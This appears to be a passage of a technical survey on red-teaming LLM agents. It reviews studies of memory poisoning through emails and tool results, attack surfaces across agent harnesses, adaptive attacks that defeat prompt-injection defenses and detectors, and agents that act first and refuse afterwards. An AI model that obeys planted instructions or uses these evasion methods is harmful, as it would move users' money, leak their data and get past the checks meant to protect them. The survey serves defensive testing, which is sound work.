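Suppose a stranger emails the payment assistant a false new account number for the electricity company. For the attack to work through memory, the assistant must store the number, the memory system must retrieve it when the next bill arrives, and the assistant must then use it to pay the wrong account. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures these stages separately. Many memory systems summarize or rewrite what they save, so the stored note can differ from the email's wording as long as it keeps the dangerous meaning.

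A test that checks only whether the agent made the wrong payment doesn't show why an attack failed. The memory system may have dropped the false account number, the search may not have found it, or the model may have rejected it as untrustworthy. If the search missed it, the number is still in memory, and a differently worded bill might retrieve it.

Two early demonstrations of memory poisoning, AgentPoison (2024) and MINJA (2025), assume that the attacker has considerable access. AgentPoison's attacker can write directly to the agent's memory, while MINJA's must be able to send the agent requests. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra object that such attacks are impractical because an outsider would need the user's credentials, so they study poison that arrives through the agent's tools. Their objection is weaker for an assistant shared by a whole office,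 where a dishonest employee could already have the access MINJA requires.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) also assumes an outside attacker, who uses a document, web page or code repository to make an assistant store false memories about its user. The assistants stored up to 99.8% of these memories with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. These rates measure only the first stage of the attack, storing the memories, and not how often the false memories changed what an assistant did.

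### From stored text to a changed action

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent stored an attacker's instruction in memory and whether the instruction influenced a later session. The attacker can't read or edit the memory or pose as the user, and doesn't know which model the agent runs on. The researchers ran 3,240 test cases on two harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes, both with GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, they searched the agent's memory for the instruction. They then started a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent's response reflected the instruction.

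Their "attack success rate" is the share of attempts that put the instruction into memory, which averaged 34% on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Their "retrieval success rate" is the share of stored instructions that influenced the later session, which averaged 17% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives a completed-attack rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Mistaking OpenClaw's 34% for its completed-attack rate would overstate that rate by a factor of about six.

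Part of the difference comes from how the harnesses use memory. Hermes puts its saved memories into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks them up only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes can also turn a completed task into a new skill. When an attacker had added a step to the task, that step ended up in the saved skill in 58% of cases, and 62% of those skills affected a later session. A red-teaming tool must therefore track the skills an agent writes for itself as well as the ones its owner installs.

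Scanning incoming text misses many attacks on an agent's memory. PromptArmor, the best detector that Dash and colleagues tried, caught 84% of the attacks with explicit signs of manipulation, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, policies or past experience. A red-teaming tool should find changes by comparing the memory before and after each session instead of relying on a detector.

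For email, Slack and web browsing, Dash and colleagues put the hostile text into the prompt and labeled it as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. This makes the storage rates less reliable, because an agent that fetched the same text itself might handle it differently.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked planted text over longer periods. The attacker controls a single tool result and takes no further action. The study joined AgentDojo tasks into 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions and tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives the results for attacks not tuned to a particular memory system.

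| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the text | Later sessions that retrieved the text | Later sessions in which the agent obeyed | Runs in which the agent obeyed later at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

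Four of the systems stored at least part of the planted text almost every time, but they differed widely in what happened next. Graphiti keeps a fairly full record of each session, but its search returns short facts. In one banking run, it stored the attacker's text exactly, but the facts it returned left that text out. Mem0 stored the text less often, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts before saving anything.

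The last two columns also measure different kinds of harm. Letta and Mem0 had similar shares of runs with at least one later success, but the agent with Letta obeyed in about twice as many sessions. Attacks that succeeded once in Letta tended to keep working. Reporting only one of these rates would hide the difference.

### Why a fresh session hides these failures

A tool that starts every test with a new session and an empty memory can observe only the agent's first response to the planted text. Some harnesses save memories when a session ends or when the conversation becomes too long, so the test may stop before the agent stores anything. Even if the agent stores the text, the tool erases it before the next test.

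MemoryDojo shows how much a test can miss if it checks only whether the agent obeys an attack at once. When an optimizer tuned the attacks to A-MEM, the agent obeyed at once in 19% of runs, but obeyed in at least one later session in 71%. For Graphiti, the figures were 4% and 30%. Some of the difference arose because the later sessions gave each attack more chances to work, but attackers get those chances with real agents too.

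Besides a full reset, a red-teaming tool therefore needs a way to end the session and clear the conversation while keeping the memory, files and services as the agent left them.

To reset an agent fully, the tool has to restore the whole memory store, including any skills the agent has written. Deleting the planted note is not enough, because the agent may have copied it. If an agent obeys a false memory and then saves a record of what it did, the record can contain the attacker's instruction. With A-MEM, about 40% of the later sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one such copy.

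The memory's contents before the attack also affect the results. An empty memory can hide a leak, as in the Claude chat case, but it can also make a poisoning attack look stronger, since the planted text has nothing to compete with. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before some of their tests. The systems still stored the attacker's text about as often, but retrieved it much less. The agent with Letta obeyed in about 15% of later sessions without this history and in none with it. With Memora and the added history, the agent obeyed in only 5% of later sessions, but 45% of runs still had at least one failure. A tester should therefore use both a new memory and one that resembles months of ordinary use.

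How a tool should plant false memories depends on the threat model. Writing directly to long-term memory, as OpenART does, is a quick way to find out whether an agent would act on a false memory, but it doesn't test whether the agent would save that memory in the first place. To simulate an outsider who can only send email, the tool must deliver an email and let the agent decide what to save. A tool should support both methods and report their success rates separately.

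### OpenART's eight surfaces

Chen, Wang and colleagues also attacked each of OpenART's eight surfaces alone, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the same attack budget each time. Workspace files had the highest success rate (92.5%), followed by standing instructions (81.6%), MCP servers (73.1%) and tools (71.4%). Skills, short-term memory, the agent's plan and long-term memory each had a rate above 50%, and the published averages imply that their mean was about 68%. Attacking across all the surfaces that each agent supported had a success rate of 94.7%, slightly higher than for workspace files alone.

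This order is very different from DTap's, where planted data was the weakest channel. The two experiments used different agents, and OpenART's attacker could keep revising its changes. Workspace files are also a natural route to the leaks of private material that OpenART tests for, but they might be a poor route to an unauthorized payment. The evidence doesn't yet support a general ranking of surfaces, so a tool shouldn't skip a surface because attacks through it did poorly in another benchmark.

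The rates for the eight surfaces also can't all come from the same set of agents, because OpenART's adapters support different surfaces. A comparison of two surfaces would be fairer if it used only agents that support both.

### Harm that appears many actions later

An attack can also have a delayed effect within a single task. Chen, Wang and colleagues examined 10,000 runs in which an attack succeeded, and counted the actions between when the agent first read the altered material and when it first produced an unsafe output. The median was 37, and the middle half of the runs fell between 20 and 66. The agent typically read the altered material 23% of the way through the task and did something unsafe at 64%.

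The 37-action delay depends partly on the length of the tasks. Chen, Wang and colleagues count a median of 97 tool calls per task in OpenART, compared with 15 in DTap and 2 in AgentDojo. A task that ends after two actions is too short for such a delay. The figure also leaves out failed attacks, so it doesn't show how often reading altered material leads to harm.

The case studies suggest several reasons for the delay. Sometimes the agent's plan stays the same while a file it refers to changes, so a sensible step becomes unsafe. Sometimes the agent checks for risky content early and doesn't repeat the check when similar content turns up later in a place it trusts. In other cases, several changes are harmless separately but dangerous once the agent combines them.

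To catch such failures, a red-teaming tool has to keep the environment's state through the whole task and let the agent finish, even if it seems to have ignored the attack. The judge should examine everything the agent changed or published along the way, since the last action may be harmless. The log should mark when the agent first read each planted item, because the steps just before the harm may contain no hostile text.

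To find the cause, the tester could do as Anthropic did after its July incidents and restart the agent from an earlier point with different evidence, such as a clean copy of a suspicious file. For a memory attack, the restart snapshot must include the agent's memory as well as its files and services. Otherwise, the second run may start with the false information already in memory.

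## Experiments that change the model or the harness

A company that replaces the payment assistant's model may want to test only the new model, which is cheaper than testing the whole assistant. Several teams have run the same tasks or attacks on many combinations of model and harness. They found that the model usually makes the larger difference, but changing the harness sometimes shifts the attack success rate by ten percentage points or more, which a test of the model alone would miss.

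### OpenART's grid

Chen, Wang and colleagues attacked 15 harnesses, running each on five models. They counted an attack as successful only if both the scenario's coded check and a second judge, running on GLM-5.2, confirmed it. Overall, 85.0% of the attacks succeeded.

| Model | All 15 harnesses | Aider | Range for the other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2% | 38.2% | 52.5% to 65.4% |
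| GLM-5.2 | 87.9% | 62.3% | 82.4% to 93.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.5% | 61.2% | 83.7% to 100% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 94.6% | 66.6% | 86.6% to 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.7% | 66.7% | 88.2% to 99.5% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute 73.6% of the variation in these rates to the model and 25.2% to the harness. The total variation is the sum of the squared differences between each of the 75 rates and the overall average. Replacing every rate with the average for its model, as if the harness made no difference, reduces that sum to 73.6% of the total. Using each harness's average instead reduces it to 25.2%. The remaining 1.2% comes from combinations that did better or worse than expected from their model and harness alone.

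Squaring gives unusual cases a lot of weight. Aider's average is 26 points below the overall average, and without Aider the same calculation attributes about 92% to the model and about 6% to the harness. Without Claude Opus 4.8, it attributes about 13% to the model and about 84% to the harness. The published split therefore describes this set of models and harnesses, and doesn't mean the model is three times as important in general.

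Aider also completed the fewest ordinary tasks, so it may seem safer partly because it is less capable. A further calculation accounts for this by predicting each attack success rate from the model and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. These two factors explain 91.3% of the variation, and adding the harness raises the figure to 98.9%. Any extra information improves such a fit a little, but 15 meaningless labels would typically add only about two percentage points. The harness therefore seems to affect attack success in ways that the agent's capability doesn't explain.

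Neither calculation shows which features of a harness matter, since each harness has its own prompts, tools and memory. The experiment also used only one attack method and one set of scenarios, all about private material reaching a public output. Another attacker might exploit different harnesses more easily, and OpenART's adapters gave this attacker more surfaces on some harnesses than on others. With two of the models, most rates were already close to 100%, so a bad harness could raise them only slightly.

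### Other comparisons of models and harnesses

The harness had much less influence in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models and five harnesses on everyday tasks. Most of its safety problems come from carelessness, such as disclosing a private calendar entry. The model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in how often agents failed a safety check, and the harness for 4.7%. Some of these checks also fail answers that are only incomplete, so they measure safety imperfectly. The harness accounted for 0.36% of the variation in task success across 11 models but 16.5% among the best five, which again shows how much these percentages depend on the models chosen.

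*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and harness on coding tasks with built-in risks. The harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker models, which were vulnerable in every harness. If this pattern holds, testing the harness will become more important as models improve.

Changing the harness can have little effect on most models' safety but a large effect on one. *ClawsBench* (2026) compares four models, each in OpenClaw and in its developer's own harness. With the benchmark's extra scaffolding switched on, three of the models had rates of unsafe actions that differed by at most three percentage points between harnesses. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a rate ten points higher in Gemini CLI than in OpenClaw. *ClawsBench* attributes this to Gemini CLI's "fail-open" design, a term that usually means an action goes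 ahead when the safety check itself fails.

Some apparent harness effects are only chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that changing the harness altered about as many outcomes on ordinary tasks as running the same harness again. In the exceptions, which harness did better depended on the model. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points on one model and led by 14 on another. Liu and Han recommend reporting any difference between harnesses next to the difference between two runs of the same harness, and a red-teaming tool should do the same for attack results.

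A tool also needs to support comparing models both in a shared harness and in their developers' own harnesses. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) runs seven models in OpenClaw, so that differences between them can't come from the harness. It also tests Claude and GPT models in their developers' harnesses, which are closer to what many customers use.

### One model in two harnesses

DTap provides a simpler comparison, because Chen, Liu and colleagues used the same attacks on GPT-5.2 in two harnesses.

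| Result for GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Agents SDK | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect attack success | 46.7% | 35.6% |
| Direct attack success | 58.8% | 38.6% |
| Benign task success | 80.5% | 78.5% |

The agent was harder to attack in OpenClaw and almost as useful, but the difference in attack success varied greatly with the type of work. The success rate of indirect attacks fell from 63.1% to 26.1% on office workflows but hardly changed on legal tasks (66.2% and 65.0%).

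When Chen, Liu and colleagues kept the OpenClaw harness and replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5, indirect attack success fell from 35.6% to 17.7%, a larger drop than the one from changing the harness. Their results therefore don't clearly support their conclusion that harness design plays the dominant role for most of the agents they tested.

The comparison may also make OpenClaw look safer than it is, because the team developed the attacks against GPT-5.1 on the OpenAI Agents SDK. An attack tuned to one harness may work less well in another that is no safer. A fair test would use attacks developed separately for each harness, with the same budget. OpenART's attacker adapted to each combination, and OpenClaw had the second-lowest average there, after Aider, so at least some of its advantage may be real.

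### Acting first and refusing afterwards

Part of the gap may come from what Chen, Liu and colleagues call execute-then-refuse, the failure mentioned earlier in which an agent carries out a harmful action and then refuses. A model can write several tool calls in one turn, and some harnesses run the whole batch before the model sees any results. Suppose the payment assistant has read a planted email and writes three calls at once: look up the attacker's account, pay it $900, and open the next message. The harness runs all three, so the money has already gone when the model recognizes the fraud on its next turn and tells the owner that it won't make the payment.

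This failure was common in the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google ADK. Unlike them, Claude Code and OpenClaw run tool calls one at a time, so the model can stop after each result. Batching may contribute to the failure, but this is still a conjecture. A red-teaming tool could test it by running the same model, prompts and attacks with and without batching.

A tool that reads only the final reply would count such an attack as a failure. It would underestimate the danger most for the harnesses where this happens most often, so it might rank two harnesses in the wrong order. The tool should have the judge check the ledger, and should also log which calls belonged to the same batch so that a tester can see whether the model had a chance to stop.

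### What a tool needs to support different models

Model providers use different formats for prompts, tool descriptions and tool calls, so a harness written for one provider may not work with another's model. *Step-Zero Attack* (2026), which covers seven harnesses and six models, uses a gateway, a program between the harness and the model that translates among three formats. But translation can change the agent. This gateway replaces every attached image with a text notice, so the model never sees the image directly. A red-teaming tool should list such changes in its coverage report.

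The connection between harness and model is also a good place to keep a log. Feng and colleagues put a proxy there that records every exchange, so they don't have to interpret each harness's own session files. The proxy runs outside the agent's container and keeps the provider's access keys outside it as well. A harness's own records can be incomplete. In tests by Koc and colleagues, OpenClaw redacted long tool outputs, and Pi recorded no token counts for Gemini 4 Carbon.

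Target access also means leaving the harness's system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) as the developer wrote it. Koc and colleagues used each harness as shipped. They left out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Hermes because controlling which provider served the model would have required modifying Hermes. A general-purpose tool should likewise report a combination of model and harness as untested if running it would require changing the agent.

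Temperature is the main setting that controls how random a model's output is. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* sets it to zero for all 13 of its models and lists their exact identifiers. This makes the models easier to compare, but a deployed agent may use a different temperature. A tool testing that agent should keep the settings its owner chose and repeat each attack. It should also record the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. In ShellBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of attempts at its lowest reasoning effort and 48.9% at its highest.

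A newer or stronger model isn't always safer. In *Bad Memory* (2026), which tests attacks through memory files, the average attack success rate was 23.3% with GPT-5.2 but 60% with the stronger GPT-5.5. Among Claude models, the weaker Haiku had the higher rate, at 63.4% compared with 30% for Opus. Providers also sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a tool should log the exact version and provider, and regularly rerun a small fixed set of attacks to detect unannounced changes.

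Providers also limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. This matters in large experiments such as Feng and colleagues', which took 86,496 runs. If a tool counts a blocked request as a refusal by the model, the agent will look safer than it is. The tool should retry the request later and mark the run as invalid if it keeps failing. *Step-Zero Attack* allows each run 100 model calls and unlimited time, so a slow provider doesn't reduce what the agent can do.

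With a closed product, the tester may not be able to choose the model or even find out which one is running. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie et al., 2025) tested two such products, the commercial coding assistants Cursor and Codeium. Unmodified requests for risky actions succeeded 62.6% of the time against Cursor and 61.0% against Codeium, and the paper's automated attacker raised these rates to 72.7% and 69.9%. Such tests can find failures, but they can't show whether the model or the software around it caused them.

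### The attacker's own model

An automated attacker usually runs on a language model too, and that model may refuse to write attacks. One part of RedCodeAgent uses a model to rewrite risky code in a different form, and the model sometimes refused. Guo and colleagues supplied three models so that the tool could switch to another when one refused.

A tool should count the attacker model's refusals separately from failed attacks. Suppose the attacker model refuses to write 30 of 100 attacks, and 35 of the other 70 succeed. The success rate is 50%, because the target faced only 70 attacks. Reporting 35% would count the attacker model's refusals as attacks the target resisted.

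The attacker doesn't need to come from the target's model family. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, trained two attackers against Gemma-3-12B. The one based on Qwen3.5-9B averaged a 29.3% success rate, compared with 23.8% for the one based on Gemma-3-12B itself. This is a single comparison with a small target model, but it suggests that a tool should let testers choose the attacker's model independently of the target's.

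Training the attacker can make a larger difference. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), two attackers trained on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks succeeded in all four AgentDojo environments. Without training, the same attacker model never succeeded against either of the two targets, and neither did a fixed attack. Two testers could therefore use the same tool on the same agent and reach opposite conclusions, so the replayable record has to identify the attacker's model and training.

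### Whether attacks work on other models

Testers could avoid much of this work if attacks found on one model also worked on others. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, injections that had succeeded against GPT-5, the most resistant of the six models, also succeeded against other models 82.5% of the time on average. For injections that had succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, the least resistant, the average was 39.1%. Attacks that work on a resistant model will therefore usually work on weaker ones, but transfer in the other direction is much less reliable.

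*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports a more extreme case, in which attacks optimized on a small open model, with full access to its internals, did not transfer to frontier models. This is a problem for testers who hope to save money by developing attacks on a cheap model. However, one of the transfer tests used Qwen3-4B as its only source model.

Similarity between models does not reliably predict how well attacks transfer. DTap's indirect attacks, developed on GPT-5.1, succeeded more often against Gemini 3 Pro on Google ADK (55.7%) than against GPT-5.2 on the original harness (46.7%).

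Some attacks depend on a particular pairing of harness and model. *QueryIPI* (2025) tests malicious tool descriptions on five simulated coding agents while varying the underlying model. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time on average. One exploited how Copilot's prompt joins all the tool descriptions into a single line, and it stopped working when a different model interpreted that line differently.

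Old attacks are still worth running first, because they take little effort and any success reveals a real weakness. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of security, because a revised version may still work, as it did on the browser agents that Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested.

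## Experiments on fixed and adaptive attacks

A red-teaming tool can replay a stored list of attacks or adapt its attacks to the agent it is testing. In January 2025 CAISI, then named the US AI Safety Institute, compared the two approaches on AgentDojo with an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time.

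The team developed the new attacks on a random sample of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace and tested them on other tasks from the same workspace. The 81% therefore doesn't come from fitting an attack to one request. The attacks also worked in the other three AgentDojo environments, so an attacker might not need to know much about the agent's environment.

The October model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, but a tester who only replayed those attacks would have missed how easily a new one could succeed. The experiment covers a single model, now old, but later studies found the same problem much more widely.

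### Defenses that had passed fixed tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the defenses.

Two of the defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the search raised the attack success rate from 2% to 96%. It also got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

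Nasr and colleagues describe every adaptive attack as a loop with four steps: propose some attacks, score them, select the promising ones, and update the method for the next round. In their search, a language model rewrites earlier attempts based on what the target did, and a second model scores each new attempt from 1 to 10. While every attack is failing, a yes-or-no score would rate them all the same, and the search could not tell which ones to build on.

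People can run the same attack loop as an automated search. More than 500 took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of scenarios and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers 100%. This compares the combined results of hundreds of people with those of one program, but it shows that the program missed weaknesses that at least one person found.

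These results are strong evidence for the adaptive attack requirement, though they don't measure how much protection each defense gives in practice. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Several of the 12 tests also involved chat models without tools, and the AgentDojo tests used 80 cases from three of its environments.

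### Public competitions

Competitions bring in far more attackers than a single laboratory can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest on the Gray Swan Arena, a website where people win prizes for attacking AI models. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios. Every model failed repeatedly on all the target behaviors. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

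The organizers then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a fixed benchmark and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per behavior, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviors. With ten attacks per behavior, most models failed on nearly all of them, including models that had not been in the contest. A stored list of attacks can therefore be very effective if skilled attackers wrote it and it is still new. The organizers plan to add attacks from future contests and to keep the benchmark private so that developers can't tune their models to it.

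*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed results from the later contest with 13 models that CAISI helped to analyze. In most scenarios, a successful attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and conceal it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low rate for Opus is only partly reassuring, because participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successful attacks increased roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

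Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus, so a tool that used only those attacks would have found no weaknesses in Opus. Some attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had originally worked on. A tool should therefore replay each stored attack several times before it reports that a weakness is gone.

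The participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation up to the agent's turn, and they knew which tool call they had to cause. But they could not continue an attack over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

Gray Swan held more rounds of the contest in the first quarter of 2026 and again in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also sponsoring a three-week public contest against agent harnesses already in production. This is closer to testing an unmodified agent, since the earlier contests placed models in scenarios built by the organizers.

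### SIRAJ: reading what the agent did

Few companies can hold a red-teaming contest every time they change an agent, so a general-purpose tool needs an automated attacker. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) presents one that needs no access to the target model's internals.

SIRAJ starts from a list of the agent's tools and a kind of harm, such as leaking private data. A language model writes a seed test, which consists of a user request, the content the agent will find, and the tool calls that would lead to the harm. SIRAJ then runs the test. If the agent behaves safely, an attacker model reads the record of the agent's actions, identifies why the attempt failed, chooses from a library of persuasion strategies, and rewrites the test. SIRAJ stops at the first success or after three rounds.

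Zhou and colleagues tested whether the feedback helps the attacker or whether three attempts only give it more chances. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded within three attempts on tests that the agent had initially handled safely.

| Attacker | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, three independent attempts | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, shown its earlier attempts | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
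| DeepSeek-R1, also shown what the agent did | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| SIRAJ's small trained attacker, shown the same | 49.7% | 54.3% | 64.3% |

Showing DeepSeek-R1 what the agent did raised its attack success rate by 6.5 to 18.2 percentage points over independent attempts. The number of attempts was the same, so the gain came from the information. This is a reason to log every step during a test, since a tool that saves only the final reply has much less to show the attacker.

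The attacker in the last row is a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 1,950 of DeepSeek-R1's successful attacks, a process called distillation, and then rewarded it for breaking an agent that ran on GPT-5-mini. It wrote about a third as much text per test as DeepSeek-R1, which makes long campaigns cheaper. Its success rate against GPT-5 also kept rising after the third round. However, it did worse than DeepSeek-R1 against agents whose tools were all new to it.

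SIRAJ has a weakness as a model of indirect attacks. In one published example, the danger comes from a phishing email, but the attacker rewrites both the email and the user's request. A stranger who sends an email can't choose what the user asks the assistant to do. Surface control would keep the loop from changing that request.

### DTap-Red: changing the text and the place

DTap-Red, the attack generator in DTap, chooses both what hostile content to use and where to put it. It can put the content in the prompt, a tool, a skill or the environment, or in several of these at once. Chen, Liu and colleagues gave it more than 200 attack strategies.

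DTap-Red keeps a record of past attempts and uses the judge's feedback to revise a failed attack, for up to ten rounds. Each revision can change the strategy, the entry point or both.

For the published DTap results, the team took a fixed list of attacks developed against one agent and replayed them on the others. Running DTap-Red separately against each agent would probably produce higher success rates.

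### OpenART: evolving a plan

In OpenART, an attack can consist of several changes that depend on each other. For example, one change might place a file, and a later one might give the agent a reason to use it. Chen, Wang and colleagues represent such a plan as a graph in which each step has prerequisites and makes other steps possible.

The attacker builds a path through the graph one step at a time. It keeps a value Q for each available step e, which estimates how useful that step will be given the steps already chosen. The probability of choosing the step is:

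P(e) = exp(Q(e)/τ) / Σₑ′ exp(Q(e′)/τ)

The sum covers all the steps whose prerequisites are met. The attacker is more likely to choose steps with higher values, but it sometimes tries the others, and does so more often when τ is larger.

After the agent runs, the evaluator scores the attack. The attacker gives credit only for an improvement on its best score so far, and divides that credit among the steps on the path. For instance, if the best score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the steps share a credit of 0.3. This changes their Q values, which affect the choices in the next round.

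The attacker also keeps an archive of the best attack of each type, where the type might depend on which surfaces the attack changes. It creates new plans by altering and reusing the archived attacks. Without such an archive, a search can keep refining one early success and lose approaches that might work better later.

Chen, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the target's model and the same attack budget throughout. The full method succeeded 94.7% of the time.

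| Change to the method | Loss in attack success |
|---|---|
| Change only the agent's instructions | 13.1 points |
| Remove the archive | 3.9 points |
| Remove the division of credit among steps | 2.6 points |

Limiting the attacker to the instructions therefore lowered its success rate much more than simplifying its search did. Limiting it to workspace files lowered the rate by only 2.2 points, less than either change to the search, so the choice of surface can matter more than the number of surfaces. A tester can't know in advance which surface will work best against a given agent, so someone building a tool on a small budget should probably still connect several before refining the search. This may not hold for stronger targets, because the success rate here was already near 95% and a better search could raise it only slightly. All the versions in the table adapt to feedback, so the experiment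 doesn't measure how much adapting improves on a fixed attack.

The extra surfaces helped more on longer tasks. In a separate test on GPT-5.5, the full method beat instruction changes alone by about 2 points in the scenarios with the fewest tool calls and shortest chains of dependent steps, and by about 17 points in those with the most tool calls and longest chains. A tool that uses only short tasks could therefore make a simple attacker look almost as good as a complex one.

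Any automated attacker can also learn to exploit its own scoring system. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defense. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand. An adaptive tool needs a reliable outcome check even more than a fixed test does, because it keeps revising its attacks to raise the score and can end up exploiting scoring mistakes.

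### Where fixed tests are better

Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat. A tester can run the AgentDojo benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues on a new model with a single command. Every model receives the same attacks, so differences in the attacker's luck or effort can't explain a difference between two models' results. An adaptive attacker writes different attacks for each target. This makes the comparison fairer because each model faces attacks suited to it, but noisier because the attacker's luck and effort can vary between models.

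Fixed attacks also suit the regression tests that OWASP's manual recommends. Replaying an email that once made the payment assistant pay a stranger is the most direct check that a fix worked. Unlike a full adaptive search, it takes few enough resources to repeat after every update.

Fixed and adaptive attacks work well together. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed benchmarks soon go out of date as agents gain new features. Their program writes new attacks, along with the files and web pages each one needs, and uses a summary of its past cases to look for untried combinations. But they also made a fixed benchmark from 330 of these cases so that they could compare seven harnesses on the same tests.

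The program costs less than $0.10 per successful attack. At that rate, 330 new successful attacks would cost less than $33, not counting human review. A company could reasonably replay a fixed list of attacks after every change, run an adaptive attacker before each major release, and add any new successful attacks to the list.

### Budget, access and stopping rule

An attack success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose each hostile email has a 5% chance of making the payment assistant send money to a stranger, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n emails works is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one email, about 40% for ten, 72% for 25 and 99% for 100. Two testers could correctly report 5% and 40% for the same assistant if one allowed a single email and the other allowed ten.

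Real attack attempts are often not independent. If the assistant always fails on 5% of its tasks and never on the rest, the attack's success rate stays at 5% however often the attacker repeats the same email. CAISI's repeated tests fell between this case and full independence. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, but 25 independent attempts with a 57% chance each would almost always have succeeded at least once. Some of the attacker's goals must have been much harder to reach than others. A tool should therefore measure success at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

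The budget must also cover attempts made while developing an attack. An attacker can install a copy of the same agent, refine an email over hundreds of private trials, and send the victim only the final version. Nasr and colleagues cite a method that makes 512 queries to the model at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimize a string of just 20 tokens. A tool should count development attempts separately from those the deployed agent would receive, because the owner could notice only the latter.

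The attacker's access to the model also matters. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see inside the model, attackers who see the probabilities it assigns to its outputs, and attackers who see only the outputs. Knowledge of the defense can also help. MELON is a defense that reruns the agent without the user's request to check whether planted text is causing its tool calls. The automated search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

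SIRAJ's attacker reads every tool call the agent makes, whereas a stranger emailing a payment assistant may learn only whether the money arrives. Access to all the tool calls makes sense for finding as many weaknesses as possible, and a real attacker with a private copy of the agent could also see them. To estimate the risk from less capable outsiders, a red-teaming tool needs a setting that hides the tool calls from its simulated attacker.

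The stopping rule determines what the result means. A loop that stops at the first success shows whether a task can be broken within the budget, but not how reliably the winning attack works. The tool can measure reliability by rerunning the attack from the same starting state. If the loop stops when the tester gives up, the result is harder to interpret, because an agent that was tested less may look safer.

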